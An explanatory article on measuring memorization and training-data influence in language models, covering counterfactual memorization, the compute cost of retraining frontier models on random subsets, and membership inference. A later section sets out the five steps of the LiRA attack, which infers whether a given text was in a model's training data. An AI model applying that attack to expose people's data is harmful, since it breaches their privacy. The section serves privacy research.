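# Measuring memorization and training-data influence in frontier language models

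## What do memorization and influence mean, and how does retraining measure them?

A language model is a neural network trained on a large collection of documents to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers who study memorization and training-data influence try to determine how much any one of those documents affects the trained model. This matters in practice because a model may reproduce a person's phone number or a passage of copyrighted prose from its training data, and it may do well on a test only because the test questions were in that data.

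Some terms are needed throughout. A *token* is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of a word. A *parameter* is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training consists of adjusting them. The *corpus* is the collection of training documents, each typically one news article or one web page. An *epoch* is one complete pass through the corpus. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted a text, and it is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that did in fact come next. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$,

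$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to token number $t$ given all the tokens before it.

Training lowers this number across the corpus. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, pointed out that the ideal model for this task would have memorized which token follows every opening in the corpus. Real models are far from that ideal. Carlini and colleagues examined GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model that had gone through its 40-gigabyte corpus about 12 times. Its loss on that text was only about 10 percent below its loss on text it was not trained on. An average over a whole corpus can hide many exceptions, so they looked for individual memorized passages, even though many people took small gaps of this kind to mean that large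 language models memorize almost nothing.

### Reciting a text and depending on it

*Verbatim memorization* is a model's ability to reproduce a training text word for word, usually when given its beginning. Carlini and colleagues defined a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They had GPT-2 generate 200,000 passages from an empty prompt, and among those the model rated most probable they found the entire MIT licence, a short legal notice that programmers attach to free software. With better sampling and filtering, they selected 1,800 candidate passages. Of these, 604 contained memorized training text, including 109 news items and 54 licences, terms of use or copyright notices. Newer models also reproduce training text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-1B, which has about one billion parameters and a public training corpus,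 reproduced the next 25 tokens of many training documents when given the first 25. Licences were prominent among these documents.

Licence texts like this one occur thousands of times in GPT-2's corpus. If OpenAI had removed one copy and retrained the model, the new model would still have trained on the others and would reproduce the licence as before, so that one copy has no measurable influence. By contrast, the model will probably not reproduce a report of a local event that one news site published once. But if that report were removed, the retrained model would predict its names and quotations correctly less often.

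*Counterfactual memorization* is how much better a model predicts a text when that text was in its training data than when it was not. Zhang, Jagielski and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* because counting recited text mostly finds common text. They compared this to psychology's distinction between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. A text can be both recited and counterfactually memorized. For example, GPT-2 recited contact details and long random identifiers that occurred in a single document, and that recital presumably depended on the document.

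A model can recite a passage whose exact text was not in its training data, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected every 50-token document opening that a model could complete word for word from its first half. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, they found about 150,000 such sequences. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences word for word. When the researchers searched the corpus for text similar to a few of these sequences, they found near-copies of each that differed just enough to escape the filter. A much stricter filter, which removed any passage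 sharing five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, reduced the figure to about 1 percent, and much of what the models still completed followed a predictable pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. Recital is therefore weak evidence that a model depended on a particular document, or even that the exact passage was in the corpus.

### Feldman's definition

The comparison between a model and its counterpart that lacked one example comes from the theory of classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "bird" to an input such as a photograph. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how far a training algorithm memorizes the label $y_i$ of the example $x_i$ in a dataset $S$:

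$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = p_{\text{with}}(i) - p_{\text{without}}(i).$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the probability that a classifier trained on all of $S$ gives $x_i$ the label $y_i$, and $p_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the same probability for a classifier trained on $S$ with example $i$ removed. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the random starting values of the parameters. If the classifier predicts $y_i$ 95 percent of the time when trained with the example and 20 percent when trained without it, the score is 0.75.

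Feldman argues that classifiers must memorize some examples to be as accurate as possible, because natural data have a long tail of rare kinds with very few examples each. Suppose a dataset contains one photograph of a bird from an odd angle. It may represent a small but real group of such pictures, or it may be an outlier or a mislabelled image, and a single example isn't enough for the algorithm to distinguish these cases. An algorithm that doesn't memorize lone examples avoids fitting the outliers but also misses the real groups. In Feldman's numerical illustration, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$). About 17 percent of the samples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that does not fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than it could be.

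The definition is hard to apply directly. Training is noisy, so we learn very little from comparing one run with the example to one without it, and each example needs its own set of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that this takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ runs for $n$ examples and a standard error of $\sigma$, which means millions of runs for 50,000 images. They instead trained each model on a random subset of the data and grouped the finished models by whether their subset included a given example. The number of runs then depends only on $\sigma$, not on the number of examples.

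They also widened the definition from an example's effect on itself to its effect on any other example, which they called influence. Using 2,000 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they estimated that about 32 percent of the training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image clearly raised accuracy on a test image. These pairs included 1,462 different test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image, as expected from the long-tail argument.

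### The same definitions for text

Zhang and colleagues carried both definitions over to language models. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the corpus, $S$ a random subset of $D$, and $M(f, x)$ a measure of how well the model $f$ predicts the text $x$. Then the counterfactual memorization of a training document $x$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \subset D,\; x \notin S'}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big],$$

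and the *counterfactual influence* of a training document $x$ on another text $x'$ is

$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(A(S), x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\big[M(A(S), x')\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random subsets and the randomness of training. The formulas differ only in the text on which the models are tested. Memorization is therefore a document's influence on itself, $\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x)$, and the survey *SoK* (2023) defines it as self-influence. The formula for $\mathrm{mem}(x)$ remains the reference definition, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it without change.

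The researchers chose per-token accuracy for $M$. At each position in a document, the model predicts the next token from the true text before it, and gets one point if its top prediction is right and none otherwise. The accuracy is the average over the document, so a memorization score of 0.28 means that having the document in the training data lets the model correctly predict 28 more tokens in every hundred.

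Models whose training subset contains a document $x$ are the *IN models* for $x$, and the rest are its *OUT models*. The same model can be IN for one document and OUT for another. As an invented example, suppose eight models each train on a random half of a corpus. We consider two documents from the corpus, a news report and one of many copies of a licence. We also consider a rewritten version of the news report, which is in no training set.

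| Model | Report in subset? | Licence copy in subset? | Accuracy on report | Accuracy on licence copy | Accuracy on rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 4 | yes | no | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 5 | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 6 | no | no | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 7 | no | yes | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
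| 8 | no | no | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

For the report, models 1 to 4 are IN and average 0.61, while models 5 to 8 are OUT and average 0.32, so the report's memorization score is 0.29. For the licence copy, the odd-numbered models are IN and average 0.97, while the even-numbered models are OUT and average 0.96. Its score is therefore only 0.01, even though every model predicts the licence almost perfectly. The report's influence on its rewrite is the last-column average for models 1 to 4 minus the average for models 5 to 8, which is 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10.

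The same eight models can be used to score the report, the licence and any other document in the corpus without further training. Each document splits the models into its own IN and OUT groups, and the researcher computes its score from their accuracies. The comparison is fair because documents are assigned to subsets at random, so the two groups have, on average, the same training data apart from the document in question. With eight models, this balance is only approximate. For example, the estimated influence of the licence copy on the rewrite is 0.36 − 0.38 = −0.02, although the two texts are unrelated. This difference is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of models grows.

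### Four hundred models for each corpus

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three public corpora: RealNews (news articles), C4 (a broad crawl of the web), and the English part of Wiki-40B (Wikipedia articles). They took the first $2^{21}$ documents, about 2.1 million, from each corpus and trained 400 models on them, each on its own random 25 percent. The models had about 112 million parameters and were equivalent in design to Google's T5-base. Each document therefore had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. Because the loading software could only read documents in sequence, the team used a hash function of each document's number to choose each model's subset during loading. They checked that this gave the same statistics as ordinary random sampling. They also checked that 400 models were enough, and found that the rankings of documents by score had nearly stopped changing by 192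 models.

Each model trained on its subset for 60 epochs, far more than developers of large models normally use. The researchers chose this much repetition so that the models would fit their data closely enough for memorization to show. The models began to overfit at around epoch 5, when accuracy on held-out validation documents started to fall. At the end of training, they correctly predicted 47.6 percent of tokens in the RealNews documents they had trained on and 31.1 percent in held-out ones. The figures were 44.2 and 27.9 percent for C4, and 66.4 and 49.6 percent for Wikipedia.

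Feldman had noted that the average memorization score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. Here that gap is 16 to 17 points on every corpus, so the average score should be about 0.16 or 0.17. This is consistent with the paper's finding that 85 percent of RealNews documents never rose above 0.2. The 400 models make it possible to identify which documents score above or below the average, and why.

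Odd-looking text scored highest. A 1937 news agency item printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, a page of greyhound racing results scored 0.63, and an Arabic article with some English and a recipe for pork and noodle soup both scored 0.58. Ordinary reports of particular events scored in the middle. A report about a Texas school that withdrew a pupil's suspension scored 0.28, and one about an arrest in Bahrain scored 0.15. Documents produced in bulk from a template scored lowest. Two notices about new stock options, identical except for the company and the figures, both scored 0.036. Similar documents in the other corpora included Wikipedia stubs on unincorporated communities in Virginia and placeholder pages for former pupils of American high schools.

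The score also depends on how difficult the text is to predict. Text that every model predicts well scores low because there is little room for improvement. The hardest text also scores low, because even the IN models failed to learn it; much of it was badly formatted or garbage. Scores peak at intermediate difficulty. A high score therefore marks text that is hard to guess from the rest of the corpus but still learnable, and a good deal of that text is neither sensitive nor interesting.

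### Near-duplicates and repeated passes

Templated pages score low because the corpus contains their near-duplicates whether or not it contains the page itself. Zhang and colleagues searched RealNews for near-duplicates and found about 38,000 documents that had at least one. Among these, the correlation between a document's memorization score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. So the score tends to fall with repetition, whereas verbatim memorization rises with it. The relation between score and repetition is loose, though, and documents with no near-duplicates covered the whole range of scores.

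Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, reproduced the contrast under tighter control. They trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on strings from an artificial grammar, which let them set exactly how often each string occurred. By a recital-type measure, which counts a string as memorized once its loss drops below a fixed threshold, the model memorized the most frequent of three test strings first and the rarest last. The counterfactual measure reversed this order, though not for every grammar they tried. The reversal occurs because a frequent string shares more of its rules with other strings, so a model that never saw it can still predict it fairly well.

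A model can still recite a text that has a low counterfactual score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B on random subsets of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, and others came in families of five whose answers were identical except for one substituted token. The records in families had about a third of the self-influence of the unique ones (0.50 against 1.41, measured in loss), because the influence was spread across the versions. Yet the models' answers to the family questions were about five times closer to the true wording, by a standard measure of textual overlap. The largest influence on a unique record was on average nine times the second largest, compared with only 1.3 times for a record in a family. Meeus and colleagues conclude that one should look at all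 the influences on a text together, which seems right wherever copies are common, as they are on the web.

Repeating documents by training for more epochs raised their scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 59 percent of RealNews documents had scores that rose at every checkpoint, and no document's score fell by a meaningful amount. Only 0.5 percent of the documents stayed below 0.1 throughout.

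The score is a difference, so this growth can come from the IN models improving or the OUT models getting worse. Accuracy on unseen text was falling after about epoch 5, so both were probably happening. Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter measure that deals with this by comparing the IN model with the best result the OUT model reached at any epoch. They prove that this score can never exceed the counterfactual one. The RealNews scores after 60 epochs would be lower on this measure, though it is unclear by how much.

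### Influence on other texts

Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 models per corpus to measure influence on validation documents, which none of the models had trained on. For a typical validation document, each training document had close to zero influence; the models' knowledge of ordinary text comes from many sources. But a minority of validation documents had one or a few training documents with far more influence than the rest.

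The pairs with the highest influence were near-duplicates. The top pair in the paper's printed sample, with an influence of 0.378, is a Reuters story about Israeli archaeologists that was in both the training and validation sets, under web addresses that differed only in "http" and "https". The story's memorization score was also 0.378, because the two scores must be equal when the texts are identical. Next come news agency reports that two outlets had both carried. An article on a book by the former Pope Benedict had an influence of 0.121 on the version from another site, and two lightly edited versions of an ice hockey report had 0.067. The pair at 0.036 is two notices about turkey recalls that share official phrasing. The pair at 0.016 is an Indian minister's remarks on Darwin and an old interview with the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak, which have no visible connection. The researchers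 found nothing meaningful in the pairs they sampled below about 0.02, where noise outweighs the signal.

Generally, only documents with high memorization scores had much influence on other documents. A high score did not guarantee influence, though, and the largest influences were markedly smaller for documents with scores above 0.4. The researchers suspected that many of these documents were garbage, which a model can only memorize and which doesn't help it with anything else. The influence of valuable rare documents may also have gone unnoticed because the validation set was much smaller than the training set and contained nothing related to them.

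They repeated the exercise with 24,576 articles that a larger model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Grover, had generated after training on RealNews. The largest influences were about half as big as before, and many of the links came from templates. For example, a generated bulletin of exchange rates for the Azerbaijani currency was linked to a real one from the previous month, with an influence of 0.18. These figures measure how much a training article helped the 112-million-parameter models predict Grover's text, so they are only indirect evidence about what led Grover to write it.

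In the printed examples, strong influence came with long stretches of shared wording, but the method would have had trouble detecting much other influence. If a hundred differently worded accounts of an event each helped the model a little with a new account, each influence could fall below the noise level of 0.02. Per-token accuracy also changes only when the model's first guess changes, so a document that made the correct word more probable, but not the most probable, would not affect the score.

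The 2023 version of the paper names scale as the main limitation, since its models and corpora were orders of magnitude smaller than those of GPT-3, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, the leading models of OpenAI and Google at the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is more than 1,500 times the size of the models trained for the paper. The paper conjectures that larger models would show strong influence between texts that have no wording in common, such as two independently written accounts of one event. The experiment does not directly support this conjecture, and testing it by the same method would require training a far larger model hundreds of times.

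## What would counterfactual retraining of a frontier model cost?

Training the models takes most of the computation in a study of this kind, as Zhang and colleagues note about their own. Testing the finished models on documents takes comparatively little. We can therefore estimate the computation needed to repeat the study on a larger model from the computation for one training run and the number of runs.

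### The compute rule

The usual unit of training compute is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens during training, a standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. A token used twice in training counts twice in $D$. Some recent models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these models $N$ includes only the parameters in use.

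OpenAI published both numbers for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

In a random-subset study, each of $m$ models trains on a fraction $r$ of the corpus. If the model size and the number of epochs stay the same, each model costs $r$ times as much as a full run, and the whole study costs

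$$m \times 6N(rD) = mr \times C.$$

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on 25 percent of the data each, so $mr$ is 100. Their design would thus take as much compute as 100 full training runs, or $3.15 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-3.

Their own experiment used far less compute. Assuming their documents averaged 500 tokens, training each 112-million-parameter model for 60 epochs took about $10^{19}$ FLOP, and training the 400 models for one corpus took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The same study on GPT-3 would need about 7,500 times as much.

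### GPT-4 and the models of 2026

OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter or token count, and Google never published the size of PaLM-2, so outsiders have to estimate their training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, multiplies parameters by tokens where developers disclose both, as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B. It estimated GPT-4's compute at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, based on the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels that figure low-precision. PaLM-2 is not on Epoch's list of models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP, so a 100-run study of that model would probably need less than $10^{27}$ FLOP.

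When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers know these numbers and could publish them right away.

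Current frontier models are larger still. Training one takes around $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. A reply to that post pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

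Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the number of useful operations a chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly price. They assume a chip with a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, of which training uses 15 to 35 percent, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The prices below assume 25 percent and $2 an hour, or about $2.25 per $10^{18}$ FLOP.

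| Model | Basis of the compute figure | One run (FLOP) | 100 runs (FLOP) | Rough price of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | published size | $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.15 \times 10^{25}$ | $70 million |
| GPT-4 | estimate from hardware and duration | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{27}$ | $5 billion |
| Llama 3.1-405B | estimate from published size | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{27}$ | $9 billion |
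| Typical frontier model, 2026 | general estimate | $10^{26}$ | $10^{28}$ | $22 billion |
| Grok 4 | estimate from xAI's public statements | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $5 \times 10^{28}$ | $110 billion |

These prices could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of Grok 4 directly, from 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, and got $490 million for one run. At that price, a study would cost $49 billion, less than half the figure in the table. The study would also use 31,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 2.9 million American homes use in a year.

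Even the lower figure is roughly what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in all of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same page estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A study of Grok 4 would occupy all of that capacity for about 19 months.

At GPT-3's size, the study would cost $70 million, less than 2 percent of the roughly $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. A large developer could have paid for that, but university researchers could not. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built the *Hubble* models for memorization research and chose sizes that academics with limited computing resources could manage. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, which took about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP,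 one-thirteenth of a single GPT-3 run.

A study of the newest frontier model gets more expensive each year, even though a study of any given model gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys only about 49 percent more performance each year. At that rate, training compute rises a hundredfold in just under three years, so a 100-run study of today's frontier model would use about as much compute as a single frontier run three years from now. GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years apart, roughly fit this pattern, since 100 runs of GPT-3 would take about as much compute as one and a half runs of GPT-4.

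### How many models does the noise require?

So far, the sums assume that 400 models are enough. Whether they are depends on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect.

Suppose we want the influence of a training document $x$ on another text $x'$. Models in the same group differ in their accuracy on $x'$ because they started from different random parameters, read the data in a different order and received different subsets of the other documents. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of accuracy within each group. The average of $k$ independent models has variance $\sigma^2/k$. There are about $mr$ IN models and $m(1-r)$ OUT models, and the variances of the two averages add up when we subtract one from the other:

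$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{infl}}\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{mr} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m(1-r)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m\,r(1-r)}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. If we accept an influence $\delta$ as real only when it is at least $z$ standard errors from zero, the number of models must satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2\, r(1-r)}.$$

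The effect appears squared in the denominator, so an effect one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many models.

As an illustration, let $\sigma$ be 0.05, $r$ be 0.25 and the threshold be three standard errors. An influence of 0.02 then needs

$$m = \frac{9 \times 0.0025}{0.0004 \times 0.1875} = 300$$

models, which cost as much as 75 full runs. An influence of 0.002 needs 30,000 models, or 7,500 full runs. For GPT-3, that is about $2.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, more than the 100-run study of GPT-4 in the table.

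The value of $\sigma$ here is invented but seems the right order of magnitude. With 400 models, it makes three standard errors equal to 0.017, which is close to the threshold of about 0.02 below which Zhang and colleagues found nothing meaningful in the pairs they sampled.

If 100 reports of an event each have an influence of only 0.002, together they could raise a model's accuracy on a new report by 0.2. A researcher can look for the full 0.2 by including or omitting the reports as a block, which takes only a handful of models. But someone has to identify the block before training starts, and the result doesn't show which of the reports mattered.

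Searching a whole corpus for the documents that influenced a text requires a stricter threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about one document in 740 will exceed three standard errors by chance. Each of the 2023 corpora has 2.1 million documents, so every text examined would produce about 2,800 false discoveries. A threshold of five standard errors would reduce these to fewer than one, but would raise the number of models needed to detect an effect of 0.02 from 300 to about 830. Frontier corpora are much larger. Wei and colleagues give 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, or 15 billion documents at an assumed 1,000 tokens each. A corpus of that size would require a threshold of about 6.5 standard errors and about 1,400 models. Detecting smaller effects would increase the number of models by more than this.

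### Why not remove one document at a time?

Training noise would swamp a comparison between one model trained on the full corpus and one trained without the document. With the same illustrative $\sigma$ of 0.05, the difference between the two models has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.05$, or about 0.07, which is too large to detect an influence of 0.02. In practice the noise should be somewhat smaller because the models share all their other data, but the random starting values and the order of the data would still contribute to it.

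Repeating the comparison would average out the noise. By the same arithmetic, detecting an influence of 0.02 at three standard errors would take about 113 pairs, or 226 full training runs, for a single document. The 300 random-subset models cost a third as much and provide an estimate for every document in the corpus.

To check that 400 models were enough, Zhang and colleagues compared the memorization rankings from separate sets of 6 to 192 models. Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, began to level off near 1 at 96 models. A ranking from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, but the overlap inflates this figure because the 192 models are among the 400.

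The check is reassuring about memorization, where scores range up to 0.65 and documents often differ by much more than the noise. It doesn't show that 96 or even 400 models are enough to measure influence between different texts. By the formula above, the smallest influence that 96 models could detect is about 0.035, and most of the influences in the study were far below that.

### How frontier training differs from the 2023 experiment

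A developer with enough money and chips would still face several problems that the cost formula leaves out.

The number of epochs affects the cost. Developers normally make far fewer passes through the corpus than the 60 in the 2023 experiment. Memorization scores in that experiment grew with the number of passes, so a single pass would presumably produce smaller effects. Under the inverse-square rule, effects a third as large would require nine times as many models. Keeping the 60 epochs would multiply the tokens processed by 60, raising the compute for the study from 100 single-pass runs to the equivalent of 6,000. It would also measure memorization in badly overfitted models that no developer would release.

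Another problem is that near-duplicates remain in the training data of the OUT models. If a document has one near-duplicate and each model trains on a random quarter of the corpus, about 25 percent of the OUT models have trained on the text in some form. With ten near-duplicates, the share is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 percent. The resulting low score correctly measures what one copy contributes, but it is a poor measure of how much the text itself influences the model.

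Near-duplicates are also hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues tried the experiment on an existing version of C4 with near-duplicates filtered out. The filter had removed only about 3 percent of the documents, and the distribution of scores hardly changed. Many near-identical pages differed just enough to pass the filter. A stricter filter would catch more of them, but no filter based on shared wording will find independent accounts of the same event, which matter most for the paper's conjecture about texts with the same meaning.

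The models in such a study also differ from the model a developer releases. A quarter of GPT-3's training data is 75 billion tokens, or about 0.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 in the full run. *Compute-optimal training*, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute, uses about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla scaling. GPT-3 was already far below this ratio, and a version trained on a quarter of the data would be noticeably worse. A smaller corpus also contains fewer documents related to any given document, so that document's contribution may look larger than it is. Wei and colleagues found an effect in this direction for recital, with their models memorizing a text better when it appeared in a smaller corpus.

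Larger subsets would bring the models closer to the released one, but they cost more. Multiplying the required number of models by $r$ gives the cost in full runs:

$$mr = \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2(1-r)}.$$

In the illustration with an influence of 0.02, training on subsets of 25 percent of the corpus requires 75 runs, subsets of 50 percent require about 113, and subsets of 90 percent require about 563. The 90 percent design comes closest to answering the usual question of what would change if one document were missing from an otherwise complete corpus, but it requires seven and a half times as many runs as the 25 percent design.

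After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rule of 100 runs covers these stages only if the researchers repeat them for every model. If they skip these stages, their results describe a model that the public never uses. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than the earlier training, so each FLOP costs more. Reinforcement learning also complicates the comparison between IN and OUT models, because they generate different answers and so receive different training data from then on. This could amplify a document's influence or obscure it with noise.

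Denain and Wu list generating synthetic data among developers' uses of compute. If an earlier model learned from a document and then wrote some of a later model's training text, deleting the document from the later model's corpus would not remove all of its influence. A complete comparison would also require retraining the earlier model and regenerating the synthetic text.

Finally, the researchers need the corpus, so only the developers of the largest commercial models can run the experiment on them. *Open-weight* models such as Llama 3 come with their parameters but not their training data, and OpenAI and Google released neither for GPT-4 and PaLM-2. An outside group with unlimited computing power could train 400 models of GPT-4's size, but it could not train them on random subsets of GPT-4's data. Wei and colleagues made their models *fully open*, publishing the training data alongside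 the parameters, so that researchers would know everything the models were trained on.

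## How far has retraining on random subsets been taken?

Researchers have since trained larger language models on random subsets of larger corpora, mainly to study *membership inference*, a privacy attack in which someone tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part may indicate that a person has the disease.

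In the simplest attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on a text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is low. This method fails on licences and other boilerplate because every model predicts them well. A stronger attack compares the model with others, some of which were trained on the text. According to *SoK*, earlier researchers trained up to 100 such models to attack image classifiers and ten to attack small language models, but the cost of training makes this impractical for large language models.

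Most work on large language models therefore relied on attacks that need no extra models, and these performed poorly. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat random guessing in most settings. Where attacks had seemed to work, the texts outside the training data often came from a different period than those inside it, so the attacks may have been detecting the period rather than whether a text was in the training data. The poor results might mean that the attacks were too weak, or that a model that sees each text only once or twice retains too little of it for any attack to detect.

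### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack, or *LiRA*, is one of the strongest membership inference attacks. It has five steps:

1. The attacker draws many random subsets from a pool of texts and trains a *reference model* on each, with the same design and training procedure as the model under attack, the *target model*.
2. For a text $x$, the attacker computes the loss of every reference model and sorts the results into two groups, one from the IN models and one from the OUT models.
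3. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$.
4. The attacker computes the target model's loss on $x$, written $\ell(x)$, and divides its probability density under the IN distribution by its density under the OUT distribution:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell(x))}.$$

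5. If $\Lambda(x)$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that $x$ was in the target model's training data. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more members.

As an invented example, suppose the IN models have an average loss of 2.90 per token on a text, the OUT models average 3.00, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the target model's loss is 2.88, then $\Lambda$ is about 2. A loss of 2.88 is about twice as likely for a model that trained on the text as for one that did not.

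The first two steps are the same as in Zhang and colleagues' method, so one set of models can serve both purposes. With loss as the measure of performance, a text's counterfactual memorization is $\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}}$, or 0.10 in the example. LiRA also takes account of the spread within each group, because the attacker has to judge a single target model. If both groups have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, success depends on the ratio

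$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}}}{\sigma}.$$

Researchers usually summarize an attack's success by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. If every text had the same $d$, the AUC would be $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of 1, as in the example, gives 0.76. Counterfactual memorization can be above zero even when the AUC is close to 0.5, because the average difference can be small compared with the variation between training runs.

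### Four thousand models on C4

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA at a large enough scale to test whether earlier attacks had failed because they were weak. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion parameters on text from C4. In each experiment, every model trained on a random half of a pool of texts. The largest pool had about 100 million texts, compared with 2.1 million in each of Zhang and colleagues' corpora.

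Each attack used 128 reference models, so each text had about 64 IN models and 64 OUT models. Doubling that to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent. By the $6ND$ rule, training 128 of the largest models took about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or one-twentieth of a GPT-3 run.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes for one epoch on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. The table also includes results for two sizes from their other experiments, trained under the same rule.

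| Parameters (millions) | Training texts (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.592 |
| 44 | 2.2 | 0.620 |
| 85 | 4.25 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 7 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 15.1 | 0.689 |
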